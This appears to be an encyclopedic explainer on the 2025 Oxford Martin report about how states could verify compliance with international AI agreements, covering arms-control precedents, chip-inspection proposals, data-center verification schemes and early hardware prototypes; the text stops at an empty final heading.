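# Verification for International AI Governance: the 2025 Oxford Martin report on checking AI agreements between states

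## The problem of checking AI agreements before July 2025

*Verification for International AI Governance* is a study of how states could check one another's compliance with agreements about artificial intelligence (AI). The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, published it on 3 July 2025. Ben Harack and Robert Trager head a list of 27 authors from universities, think tanks and AI safety organizations, who state that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim. They reviewed the literature and held informal exchanges across disciplines such as cryptography, machine learning and international relations. They did not test equipment, so their conclusions about what is feasible are informed judgments.

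*Verification for International AI Governance* defines verification as any process by which the parties to an agreement can assess whether the others comply. The Prover is the state that says it complies and tries to show it. The Verifier is the state or institution that judges whether it does. Between rivals, each state is often both Prover and Verifier. Unilateral verification relies on satellites or spies and needs no help from the Prover. Cooperative verification requires the Prover to take part, for example by admitting inspectors.

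### Why an agreement may depend on detection

Suppose two rival states agree not to train any AI model above a certain size without an outside safety review. Both would be better off if both kept the agreement than if both broke it, but each would do best by breaking it while the other kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, each state does better by cheating, whatever the other does. When the game repeats, cooperation can survive, because a state that cheats loses the other's cooperation later. Harack and colleagues point out that this works only if each side can tell when the other has cheated.

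A small calculation shows how much the speed of detection matters. (The numbers are an illustration and do not come from the Oxford study.) Let R be what each state gets per round when both comply, P what each gets when both cheat, and T what a state gets by cheating while the other complies, with T > R > P. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a state gives to the next round relative to the present one. Cheating goes unnoticed for k rounds, after which the other side cheats too, for good. A state that always complies earns R/(1 − δ) in total. A cheat earns T for k rounds and P ever after, which comes to [T(1 − δ^k) + Pδ^k]/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good when

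δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. If the other side reacts after one round, δ must be at least 0.50. If it takes four rounds, δ must be at least 0.84, so only a fairly patient state would keep the bargain. The formula holds only if the injured state punishes, which no inspection system can guarantee.

States did not agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had solved the problem of verification, which took decades. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. A state can do without checks when cheating by others would do it little harm. Harack and colleagues expect AI to be closer to the chemical case, since its strategic value may be high.

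### What inspection gives away

Information that proves a state is complying with an agreement may also expose its secrets, a problem known as the transparency-security tradeoff. An inspector who visits a military base to count warheads, for example, also learns something about the base. Harack and colleagues note that Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors in Iraq because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security apparatus to attack his regime. The same worry about secrets helped to keep inspections out of the Biological Weapons Convention. Offensive and defensive biology look so similar that serious inspections would have required access to the civilian biotechnology industry and its trade secrets.

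The tradeoff is less severe when a check reveals nothing beyond the point at issue, or when the other side's spies already know the rest. Cold War negotiators spent years looking for checks that revealed so little. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recounts that the Soviet Union rejected inspections in the arms talks of the early 1970s because it feared espionage. Both sides were left with satellites and other remote monitoring. In later inspections under the New START treaty, a soft cover hid the front end of each opened missile, so that inspectors could count the warheads without learning their design.

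The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, was the turning point. It was the first arms control agreement between the two countries to include inspections on the ground, according to the US On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994). Teams of up to 30 inspectors lived outside the gates of a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia and another at Magna, Utah, and checked the vehicles that came out. By June 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, according to Brookings' *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces*.

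Inspections under the treaty did not run smoothly. In 1990 the Americans at Votkinsk wanted to start using CargoScan, an X-ray system for imaging the missile railcars that left the plant. According to an online history by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Soviet officials objected to the storage of the tapes, the operating procedures and the X-ray safety rules. On 1 March they refused to let a railcar go through the scanner, and it sat in the American compound under constant watch for eight days. They then opened the missile canister for the inspectors to look inside and moved the railcar out unscanned. Two more railcars followed. The US Secretary of State protested. A joint group of experts spent five days at the plant, and by the end of the month the scanner was running under revised procedures. Harack and colleagues note that work on the treaty's verification equipment began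 years before anyone signed, and say AI agreements may need a similar head start.

The end of the INF Treaty shows the limits of detection. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, the United States accused Russia of developing and deploying a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, and Russia repeatedly denied any violation. Baker tentatively judges that American monitoring worked, but the treaty still ended when the United States withdrew.

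### Proving that something is absent

A state can prove that it has a capability by using it, but proving that it lacks one is much harder, because it must rule out every place where the capability might be hidden. Inspectors can check a declared site against its declaration, but they have no such starting point for an undeclared site.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its standard agreements covered declared facilities. After the Gulf War of 1991, it emerged that Iraq had come close to a bomb, partly in buildings next to the ones that inspectors visited. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret facilities under the same kind of agreement. The IAEA responded with an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors look at a much wider range of places, though in practice the agency still depends on national intelligence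 agencies for tips on where to look. Baker found no known major failure under the stronger rules. This is limited evidence that they work, because there is also no known case of a state trying to build or run secret nuclear fuel facilities while under them.

One way to make checking easier is to count a key input that is in limited supply. If a Verifier knows roughly how much of it a state has and can account for most of it, little is left for a hidden program. For nuclear weapons that input is uranium or plutonium, and for AI the best candidate is computing hardware.

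### What there is to count in AI

Developers make an AI model from data, algorithms (the code that turns data into a model) and compute (the specialized chips used to train and run models). A model's life has roughly three phases, all of which use compute: training creates the model, fine-tuning adjusts its behavior, and inference runs it to do work.

Data and algorithms are hard to control because anyone with access can copy them, and showing that no copy exists is very difficult. Chips are physical objects, and few companies can make the best ones. The Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines needed to make cutting-edge chips, and TSMC of Taiwan makes most of those chips. A large data center also needs a building, a power supply and cooling, all of which leave traces.

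Satellites can show that a data center exists and roughly how big it is, but not what it computes. The same chips can train a forbidden model, train a permitted one, or serve customers, and these uses look alike from above. Size might be a clue if only huge sites could train advanced models, but Harack and colleagues assume that developers could spread the training over many small sites. This is one of their four deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Spies or hackers may learn more, but a state that finds a violation this way may keep quiet because publishing the evidence could expose its source. "Verification for International AI Governance" concludes that, for rules on what computers do, unilateral verification can only support cooperative verification.

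*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the broader objection that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that trained experts can confirm independently, while there is no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from AI before they happen. This objection applies most strongly to agreements about how a model will behave. A limit on the amount of compute in a training run is closer to being measurable, and the early proposals concentrated on limits of that sort.

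### Proposals from 2023 and 2024

The most important earlier work for the Oxford study appeared in March 2023. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a large language model of the time, proposed that chips keep evidence of their own use. During training, each chip holds a slice of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts to produce the finished model. At random moments, the chip's built-in software would save a copy of that slice and log a short digital fingerprint of it. If the owner could predict these moments, they could swap in false weights just beforehand. The owner would also keep a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.

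Inspectors would later pick chips at random, read the fingerprints and ask for the transcripts that account for them. To test a transcript without exposing trade secrets, the two sides would rerun short stretches of the training on a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust, with no outside connection. A directory tracking each chip's owners from the factory onward would make it hard to train on secret chips.

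Sampling is what keeps the workload down. Suppose a forbidden run takes H operations over T days, and the Prover owns C chips that each perform a operations per day. The run occupies at least H/(aT) chips, so a chip picked at random took part with probability H/(aTC). If chips save f snapshots a day on average, a chip that took part holds at least one from the last T_m days with probability 1 − e^(−f·T_m). The product of the two probabilities, q, is the chance that one inspected chip exposes the run. To catch the run with probability p, inspectors must check at least s chips in every period of T_m days, where

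s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)] · (T_m/T)

The guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the threshold H, because snapshots from the first H operations incriminate nobody.

Shavit calculated how many chip inspections would give a 90 percent chance of detecting a training run within 30 days, assuming one snapshot every ten days. If a Prover owned 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, detecting a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would take about 24,300 inspections a year. Detecting a run 400 times larger would take 60. For a worldwide system, Shavit assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a run of 10^25 operations. This would require 232,000 inspections a year, or about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The estimate grows in proportion to the number of chips. Harack and colleagues wrote in 2025 that millions to tens of millions of chips were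 in use, and for thirty million the same formula gives about 700 inspectors.

The scheme's weak point is the transcript, because an owner might forge an innocent one that leads to the same weights, and Shavit had no proven and efficient method for exposing the forgery. Existing methods for an easier version of the problem were rules of thumb, and other researchers had already found ways to fool them. The scheme also missed small training runs and the many chips already sold without the necessary security features. There was no straightforward way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling, so some chips would have to stay exempt. Harack and colleagues call this scheme the primary inspiration for much of their work, but they leave out the snapshots because the necessary hardware features are not yet available.

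Baker followed with a study in April 2023 that examined whether states would tolerate such a system, and gave a qualified yes. States had already disclosed the sites of nuclear plants and even missile bases, and rough calculations suggested that inspecting data centers would cost about as much as nuclear inspections or less. But someone first had to develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing what ran on them, and states had to set up a limited system early, which they could strengthen later as they had strengthened the IAEA's. Baker left the first task to technical work like Shavit's, which was unfinished.

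In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (August 2024), Wasil, Reed and colleagues examined a wider set of ten methods for detecting unauthorized training runs and data centers, and identified ways a state might evade each one.

| Method | Possible evasion |
|---|---|
| **Without the suspected state's consent** | |
| Satellite and infrared imaging | Build underground, release heat into water |
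| Whistleblowers | Keep the staff small and secret |
| Energy monitoring | Put the data center inside a power plant |
| Customs data | Make chips at home, use older ones |
| Financial intelligence | Buy through shell companies |
| **With access to sites** | |
| Data center inspections | Hide hardware, doctor the logs |
| Chip factory inspections | Hide production capacity |
| AI developer inspections | Hide code, work in an unregistered organization |
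| **With rules on chip design** | |
| Chip location tracking | Alter the chip, fake its location |
| Automatic reporting by chips | Alter the built-in software, spread out the training |

Wasil and colleagues hoped that several imperfect methods together would cover one another's gaps. They did not test this, and some of the gaps coincide because older chips can escape both customs checks and any method that relies on features built into new ones. They left it to others to test a complete system by trying to cheat it, and to work out how to make the chip features tamper-proof and how to respond to a violation. Their ten methods also dealt only with the development of AI, which left open how to detect a forbidden use of a finished model.

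## The report's assumptions and its verdict on each kind of agreement

Harack and colleagues considered a wider range of cases than the earlier proposals, including agreements to share AI as well as restrict it, the use of models as well as their training, and armies as well as companies. They also made four assumptions unfavorable to the inspectors, reasoning that a scheme that works in hard conditions should also work in easier ones.

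### Four pessimistic assumptions

The first assumption is that developers can spread the training of a large model over many distant data centers with little loss of efficiency. If so, an agreement cannot exempt small sites, because a developer could split one forbidden training run into a thousand jobs that each look harmless. Harack and colleagues say that inspectors could check small jobs at random. If they checked 0.3 percent of all jobs, for instance, they would have about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of the thousand. They would also have to recognize that job as part of a larger run by comparing jobs from different places and times.

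Later research mostly supports this assumption. In standard training, groups of chips each hold a copy of the model, work through different data and exchange corrections after every step. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, notes that this traffic can slow training more than the computing does. DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) lets each group take many steps alone before the groups average their results. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that such methods often cut the exchanges by a factor of 500, which might make ordinary internet connections fast enough.

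*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters, trained over ordinary internet links by unvetted participants. INTELLECT-1, an earlier run across the globe, had produced a model with 10 billion. The new model scored competitively against models of similar size trained in single computing clusters, but the data and training recipes differed, so the comparison does not isolate how distributing the work affected performance.

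That penalty is still uncertain. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) reports that the method can match standard training on the same compute budget, but that less frequent exchanges make it harder to combine the groups' results well. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, found no clear measurements of how the penalty grows with model size and the spread of the sites.

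Large companies are interested too. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, presents a further version of the method. In *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, sketches a 10-gigawatt training run over a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometers, but expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first. Microsoft and Google are already building linked gigawatt-scale data centers that could share a run, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Satellites can easily find sites that big. A run over many small sites would be much harder to spot. *Covenant-72B* makes such a run plausible, but nobody has publicly shown that it would be efficient for the largest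 models.

The second assumption is that algorithms may improve quickly, so a compute limit could go out of date. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year, and an agreement sets its limit just below the amount needed today. Three years later, a developer could reach the same ability with about an eighth of the compute the limit allows. Harack and colleagues therefore want agreements to provide for rapid changes to their thresholds. They warn that crude measures, such as restricting how chips may be wired together, may be difficult to adjust. Their evidence for rapid progress is historical and includes a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and others. The low-communication methods are a newer example of better algorithms, but they reduce traffic between chips rather than computation, so they are little evidence of how fast a compute limit would go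 out of date.

The last two assumptions are that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that future treaties may have to govern even that work. If negotiators cannot exempt it, states are unlikely to accept a plan that lets foreign inspectors read the data. Even a list of chip locations becomes a problem, since an army that depends on its chips will not want a rival to know where they are. This is why Harack and colleagues emphasize automated tests that reveal only their result. Such tests are harder to build than the checks civilian AI may need, and Harack and colleagues accept that simpler checks might work sooner for less sensitive uses.

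### The hopeful premises

The study also makes some optimistic assumptions, chiefly that there is political will. Harack and colleagues say that without it, AI computations will remain largely unverifiable. They estimate what states could achieve if they made the effort, but do not predict that they will.

The report also expects specialized AI chips to keep a large advantage over ordinary hardware, and powerful AI to keep needing a lot of compute. A cyberweapon may take only a few hundred dollars' worth of common equipment, whereas the report puts the cost of training even a middling AI system at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. This premise is in tension with the assumption about algorithms. If algorithms improve fast enough, hardware that isn't counted under any agreement will be enough for dangerous models. The checks might still work, but they would cover a shrinking share of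 those models.

### Five families of agreement

Harack and colleagues group possible agreements by what a Verifier would need to check. Their summary gives one example for most groups and two for regulation. The verdicts are approximate, and the summary gives no detection rate for a "yes".

| Family | Example | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limitations* | Yes, with political limitations* |
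| Transfer resources | Share AI chips | Yes, with political limitations* | Yes, with political limitations* |
| Pool resources | Joint work toward an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detect and respond to dangerous computations | No | Maybe |
| Regulate | Rules on data center computations | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

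*The sending state must find the risk of misuse tolerable.

If states agree to share what they learn about the dangers of AI, the receiver can test whether a finding is genuine by repeating the experiment, but it may never learn of findings that the sender withheld. The World Health Organization's rules on reporting disease outbreaks are a discouraging precedent, because states have failed to report consistently during major emergencies. The sender also faces the risk that the receiver might pass the knowledge on, use it for weapons or fail to protect it from theft.

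The risk of misuse by the receiver limits transfers of chips in the same way. A sender can ask to inspect the data centers where the chips go, but the receiver cannot easily prove that its controls on people and equipment are complete. Better digital checks would help only a little, so the verdict stays the same after five years. The sender could keep the chips at home and offer remote access, but then the receiver would have to trust that nobody will cut it off. Receivers may also distrust the technology they are offered. When the United States considered giving Pakistan technology to secure its nuclear arsenal, the Pakistani government feared that the technology would let the United States block the use of the weapons.

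Pooling is easier to verify because the members set up a shared institution and can watch how it uses their contributions. The European Coal and Steel Community did this with industries central to national power. However, the clear "yes" applies to a project that leaves its members free to do as they like outside it. Harack and colleagues also describe a single international project for the most dangerous AI, with a ban on rival efforts. To verify that ban, states would need the same checks they would need for regulation, and those checks are not ready.

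The report's verdict on an emergency system is "maybe", for political reasons as much as technical ones. Such a system would have to find dangerous AI computations, warn governments about them and perhaps stop them. Detection needs deep access to what chips are doing, and there is no acceptable way to get that access yet. Even with it, a mechanism that can switch off AI systems could help an enemy in wartime. If several states could each veto the mechanism's use, it might almost never operate, much as vetoes often block action by the United Nations Security Council.

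The verdict on data center regulation changes from "no" to "yes" only if new equipment lets a state prove what its chips have computed while keeping the data secret.

### Rules on making models and rules on using them

Training a large model is a big, bounded project. A developer can write down the data, algorithms and settings beforehand. A Verifier can have these tested before the run starts, watch for dangerous abilities during the run, or examine the record and the finished model afterward. Checks after the run can be more thorough, but the forbidden model may already exist by then, while checks before the run can prevent the violation.

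Fine-tuning is harder to control because small changes to a model take little compute. Harack and colleagues consider full control nearly impossible if copies of the weights are widely available. States could keep the copies in a few guarded places. Developers might also learn to build models that resist fine-tuning, but this would hinder users who want to fix faults and testers who use fine-tuning to bring out hidden abilities.

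Deployment, the use of a finished model, is harder still to verify. It happens in many places and involves more private information, and most methods of proving that a model produced a given answer are many times slower than producing the answer. Whether a use is harmful can also depend on context, since the same request to find flaws in a computer system might come from a security tester or a criminal.

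Harack and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of exchanges after the Prover has committed to a record of all of them. This would expose a state that broke the rules routinely, but it would do much less against rare, serious misuse. With a 1 percent sample, a single exchange that helped someone build a biological weapon would be missed 99 times out of 100. The researchers note that a small amount of use may be enough for such harm, and that inspectors might therefore have to examine a large share of all use. The "yes" for data center rules is thus more convincing for some rules than for others. A rule that only approved models may run is fairly simple to check, since it requires little more than the identity of the model and of the hardware, but a rule on what people may ask is much harder to check.

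### Weapons and other mobile devices

Harack and colleagues treat weapons as the hardest case among mobile AI-enabled devices. Nearly any detail of a weapon's design can help an enemy counter it, so the tradeoff between transparency and security is especially severe. They consider four kinds of proof.

A state could show that a weapon's AI has no access to certain functions, such as firing. An inspector, perhaps from a neutral country, would study the design and examine the devices. But this would expose the design, and the state could alter the hardware later. The state could also let an automated system elsewhere send the order to fire, but the weapon would then have to stay in contact with that system, and an enemy might jam the link.

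A state could also show that the device has too little processing power, memory or electricity for full autonomy. These details are sensitive too, and if algorithms improve as fast as the study assumes, autonomy may require less and less computing power.

For rules on how the AI behaves, the state must prove both that a model passed its tests and that the weapon contains that model. Software updates make this difficult because the owner can install a different model after the inspectors leave. The least speculative remedy is to load the model in a jointly verified facility, where the device would encrypt the model with its own key and produce a fingerprint that identifies the model. Inspectors could later check the fingerprint, possibly even on wreckage, without seeing the model. Harack and colleagues know of no existing hardware that does this. A stricter design would tie one model permanently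 to one device, but then the owner could not update the model.

Proving that a weapon's actual use followed the rules is the hardest task. A chip could enforce simple rules, but the checks would add to its workload, the owner could study them and find a way around, and a military may refuse a weapon that can shut itself down. Alternatively, the weapon could log its actions and the state could issue cryptographic commitments, short strings that lock in the logs' contents without revealing them. Reviewers could then examine the logs years later, knowing that nobody had rewritten them. The logging needs no speculative technology, though storage may be a problem. The review is the main obstacle, because it would be extremely hard to turn the laws of war into automatic tests, and human reviewers would learn things about the state's operations and equipment that the check did not require.

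The verdict of "limited" after five years reflects some hope for the fingerprinting hardware and for ways to inspect designs without revealing them, but it does not depend on militaries accepting either. Reviewers of the study pointed out that diplomatic talks on autonomous weapons were moving toward softer measures. Each state generally applies its own reading of the rules, and other states see little of how it does this.

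### Choices for negotiators

Harack and colleagues leave many decisions to governments, including which stage of AI production to regulate. They favor early stages, such as chips and training, because rules there can shape everything that follows, much as control of coal and steel limits the supply of tanks. But early rules are too blunt to let a model help a security tester while forbidding it to help a criminal. Rules on use can make that distinction, but checking compliance with them requires looking into far more private activity.

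States must also decide which chips to cover. A few million are at the cutting edge. Including older AI chips would make the task larger, and including gaming cards would add a very large number of chips. Harack and colleagues suggest that states might start with the most capable chips and extend the rules later.

No arms agreement has offered perfect certainty of compliance, so the parties have to decide how much is enough. Verification for International AI Governance considers how much a rival should worry about 20 percent of a state's AI hardware if the other 80 percent is checked perfectly. The report gives no general answer, because the risk depends on the purpose of the agreement. If the agreement forbids a training run that would occupy all of a state's chips for three months, the unchecked fifth would need 15 months, assuming its chips are as good as the rest and using fewer chips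 loses no efficiency. A rival might catch the violation by other means in that time. If the agreement forbids a small model that can design pathogens, the unchecked fifth is far more hardware than a cheat would need.

Independent checks can raise certainty. If a cheat has a 20 percent chance of evading one check and a 5 percent chance of evading another, and the checks fail for unrelated reasons, the chance of evading both is 1 percent. But if every trick that defeats the stronger check also defeats the weaker one, the chance remains 5 percent.

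The Verifier and the Prover can also bargain over when checks happen. The Verifier wants to catch violations early, while the Prover may want to wait until its secrets are less sensitive. They could start with long delays and shorten them as trust grows, using cryptographic commitments to keep the Prover from changing its records before a check.

States can check compliance themselves or have an international body do it. They can also leave the checking to national regulators and have outsiders judge only whether those regulators apply the agreed standards, as happens in civil aviation. Direct checks give a Verifier better information, but a Prover can protect its secrets more easily when its own regulator does the checking. Harack and colleagues take no position on whether a new international institution is desirable, though they think one is most useful when three or more states have complicated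 rules to manage.

"Verification for International AI Governance" also does not endorse any treaty. It leaves out most forms of enforcement, including sanctions and war, and discusses only those that affect verification itself. For example, chips might need a license to run. If the Verifier issued the licenses, it could stop a state that left the agreement from using its own chips. It could also withhold licenses for unrelated political reasons, and a Prover would have to accept that risk before signing.

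## How the report would check rules on data centers

The report concludes that rules on data centers could be verified after five years of serious effort. This conclusion rests on an ideal that Harack and colleagues call verifiable confidential computing, in which only the Prover can tell what its chips computed, but it can later prove exactly and completely what they did. Proving completeness is harder, because existing methods can show that a computation took place but not that the same chips did nothing else. No existing system meets the ideal, so the report proposes approximating it with two data centers that both sides have inspected, one run by the Prover and the other on neutral ground.

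### One training run, step by step

Suppose the Prover has agreed not to train its large models on certain data about dangerous pathogens, and now wants to train a new model. Before the run, inspectors go through the Prover's data center and confirm which machines it contains and how they are connected. Harack and colleagues think such a visit would reveal little, because a person walking past a chip cannot tell what it is computing. There are too many chips for frequent inspections, so cameras, acoustic detectors and other sensors monitor for tampering between visits. Inspectors return when the Prover replaces equipment, when the Verifier demands a visit, and at random.

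The building would also have a digital perimeter, a boundary that data cannot cross unnoticed. The two sides could cut the site off from all networks and have couriers carry encrypted files in and out. They could pass all traffic through hardware that records it, or use a key from each side to encrypt everything that leaves, so that neither side can read it alone. Each option works only if no transmitter is hidden inside, and transmitters become easier to smuggle in as electronics shrink.

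As the model trains, the hardware sends the Verifier a stream of cryptographic commitments to the data, code and settings. A commitment is usually the output of a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns the word "hello" into a 64-character string that begins 2cf24dba. Capitalizing the first letter gives an unrelated string that begins 185f8db3. If the Prover hands over the first string today and reveals "hello" next year, the Verifier can run the function again and check that the strings match. Nobody has publicly shown a practical way to find other data that produce the same string. The string does not reveal the word, but a Verifier could hash guesses until one matched. To prevent this, the Prover can add a long random number to the data before hashing and reveal both later.

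After the run, the Prover sends its encrypted records to the neutral data center. The machines there decrypt the records out of sight of both sides, hash them and compare the hashes with the commitments. A match shows that the Prover sent the data from the original run, not a cleaned-up version.

The Verifier's tests then run on the real data. In this example, a program might search the training data for forbidden documents on a secret list. The list has to stay secret because a Prover who knew it could disguise those documents. The Prover also needs to know that the tests won't reveal its own secrets. Both sides can inspect the system that runs the tests, but part of each test remains hidden, so a test presented as a compliance check could actually report whether the model uses some valuable technique. Harack and colleagues propose "meta-evaluations", which check that a hidden test does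 what its owner declares, but they accept that these may never be perfect.

Only the result of the check leaves the building, and the machines delete the data. Proving the deletion takes time. In *Memory Wipes*, Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that builds verification prototypes, estimates that wiping a unit of Nvidia's GB200 system takes about 24 hours because disks write slowly. Without this permanent storage, it would take about 43 minutes.

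In a stricter version of the scheme, keys from both sides lock the finished model until it passes. The Prover cannot use the model before then, so it has a reason to clear up any doubts quickly. But the lock also lets the Verifier delay the use of a model that cost a lot to train.

### How much a sample can show

The Verifier can test a random sample of the run instead of all of it. Suppose, for illustration, that the Prover has committed to the run in many separate segments, and 1 percent of them break the rules. If the Verifier opens 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one bad segment is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. The number of openings needed depends on the share of bad segments and hardly at all on the total number of segments. If only one segment in 10,000 is bad, the same chance of detection requires about 30,000 openings. A few forbidden documents in a huge training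 set could be that rare, so for a rule against them the Verifier might want automated tests to cover everything.

The calculation assumes that the tests detect any bad segment they are run on, and that the Prover committed to every segment before learning which ones the Verifier would choose.

### Two ways to produce the commitments

The commitments are useful only if they describe what the chips really did. One way to ensure this is confidential computing, and states could start with Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, which already support it. The chip uses an internal secret key to sign a statement of which code it is running, and it keeps the data hidden even from the machine's operator. Both sides can first review the code to confirm that it issues correct commitments. A valid signature then shows that the chip is running that code.

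However, anyone who extracts the key can sign false statements, and the Prover has the chips in its own building. Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia did not design the protection on Hopper chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. In 2025, academic researchers published physical attacks that broke confidential computing protections on widely used server processors. An attacker has to reach the hardware first, so these weaknesses make the inspections and sensors more important.

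The alternative is new network equipment at the edge of the data center, which would copy all traffic for the Prover to store and send commitments to the Verifier. States could also put these devices around each pod, a group of dozens to hundreds of chips that work together. The chips inside would not need to be new or trusted. Recording all the traffic between individual chips would be impractical. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND study, calculates that one such recording device would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds. Much less traffic crosses the edge of a pod, but recording there gives the Verifier evidence only of what goes in and out.

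States could use both methods at once, so that a cheater would have to defeat two systems. The systems would not be fully independent, because the neutral data center also relies on confidential computing.

### Why the report prefers separate devices to new chips

Chipmakers could also build new verification features into future AI chips. Harack and colleagues prefer devices separate from the chip, mainly because nobody can fully inspect a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Such a chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers. An examiner might photograph each layer and strip it off to reach the next, but there is no known way to prove that another chip is identical to the one destroyed. The two sides could instead watch the chips being made, but chip designers and manufacturers guard their methods closely. A network device may not need the most advanced chips, so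 the two sides could build it together from older, simpler parts that they can examine.

The report estimates that states might design, build and deploy off-chip devices in as little as several months of focused effort. New on-chip features would take several years, because manufacturers would have to produce enough of the new chips to make up a meaningful share of all AI compute. A whole verification system, including the neutral data center, would take a few years of serious effort.

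Simple electronics may be harder to trust than this suggests. The verification researcher Cankaya notes in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* that nuclear arms control specialists spent three decades trying and failing to build electronic systems that both sides could trust. Even a network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable, needs a complex processor to turn light into bits.

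Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a way around the problem. In their design, the Verifier relies on one processor to hash the traffic, and a passive optical splitter gives the Prover a copy of everything this processor sends. The Prover can check that only hashes reach the Verifier, but cannot alter them. Another part of the device overwrites packet fields that could hide messages, and sends the packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries as little information as possible. Some of those fields need random values, which either side could abuse if it chose them alone. Each side therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

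### What prototypes have shown

Ansari (2026) observes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that policy proposals often rely on hardware mechanisms that engineers have hardly examined. Cankaya and colleagues have not built their device, but they ran a software simulation at about 39 megabits per second. A single link at the edge of a data center typically carries 100 gigabits per second. They expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

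Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes tests of the hashing step on real equipment, using a link that carries 400 gigabits per second. A server with 32 processor cores kept up with packets of 1,500 bytes or more, but not with much smaller ones. The hashing methods that kept up at 1,500 bytes use a secret key, and a Prover who learned the key might be able to forge data with a matching hash. BLAKE3, a hash function that needs no key, kept up only with packets of 9,000 bytes. A specialized network processor, which would take up less space than a server, reached only about 162 gigabits per second. Putting a server on every link is unlikely to be acceptable where there are more than 10,000 links, and Amodo expects some verification plans to need specialized chips. The two sides would then have to find a way to trust those chips, so several months looks optimistic for large sites.

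A cruder check limits how fast groups of chips can exchange data, regardless of what the data contains. Large training runs need constant exchanges between groups, while answering users needs very few. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested this on two machines with two Nvidia A100 chips each. Training moved 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the machines. Generating text, images and video stayed below 1 megabyte per second, apart from a burst when the model first loaded. A hard limit of 1 megabyte per second therefore stopped ordinary training from finishing in a reasonable time.

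Sarbakysh and Moskvin also trained a model with DiLoCo, a low-communication method, which cut the total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. They conclude that the limit still worked against this attempt to evade it, but by a much smaller margin. At 1 megabyte per second, 10 terabytes would take nearly four months to send, and 100 gigabytes just over a day. The test was far smaller than a real data center, and the measurements came from software on the machines under inspection, which a dishonest Prover could try to alter.

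Larger trials were under way by the summer of 2026. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the firm was building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot combines network taps with recomputation, in which another machine repeats some of the work to check the declared results. The startup Lucid Computing was running a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes its findings, including negative ones.

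Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* reports that Amodo's own review of the field found good progress on algorithms but much less on turning them into working systems. The review graded the security of recomputation servers, the assurance that taps are properly installed, and physical security and audits as "not on track". Attempts to break recomputation had not begun, though a hostile state would need to be convinced on all of these points.

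### Control, human judgment and military chips

Harack and colleagues envisage the parties building, maintaining and securing the neutral data center together, and suggest there could be several in different jurisdictions. Location matters if a state quits the agreement, because a government can seize anything on its territory. A Prover that quits keeps its own data center and chips, but it may have to retrain any model that is still locked with keys from both sides.

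Automated tests may not settle every case, since a test can give an unclear result and some rules call for judgment. An agreement could admit human assessors to examine the data inside a tightly controlled facility, routinely or only when the automated tests are inconclusive. To protect the Prover's secrets, the assessors might be allowed to report only "compliant" or "not compliant". A state with very sensitive data could still object, because the assessors would remember what they had seen.

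Militaries may refuse to reveal where their chips are, so Harack and colleagues suggest putting small military data centers in standard shipping containers. Both sides would inspect the hardware and switch on its monitoring, and the military could then move the container anywhere. The container would keep sending evidence that nobody had tampered with it, over a network that the military runs to hide the location.

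The sensors might still reveal the container's location. A Verifier could set off an electromagnetic pulse or a minor earthquake and use the timing of the sensors' reaction to locate the container. Repairs would also be awkward, because the military would have to bring the container back for inspection or leave broken chips in place. Harack and colleagues call the idea highly speculative.

### Where the scheme is weakest

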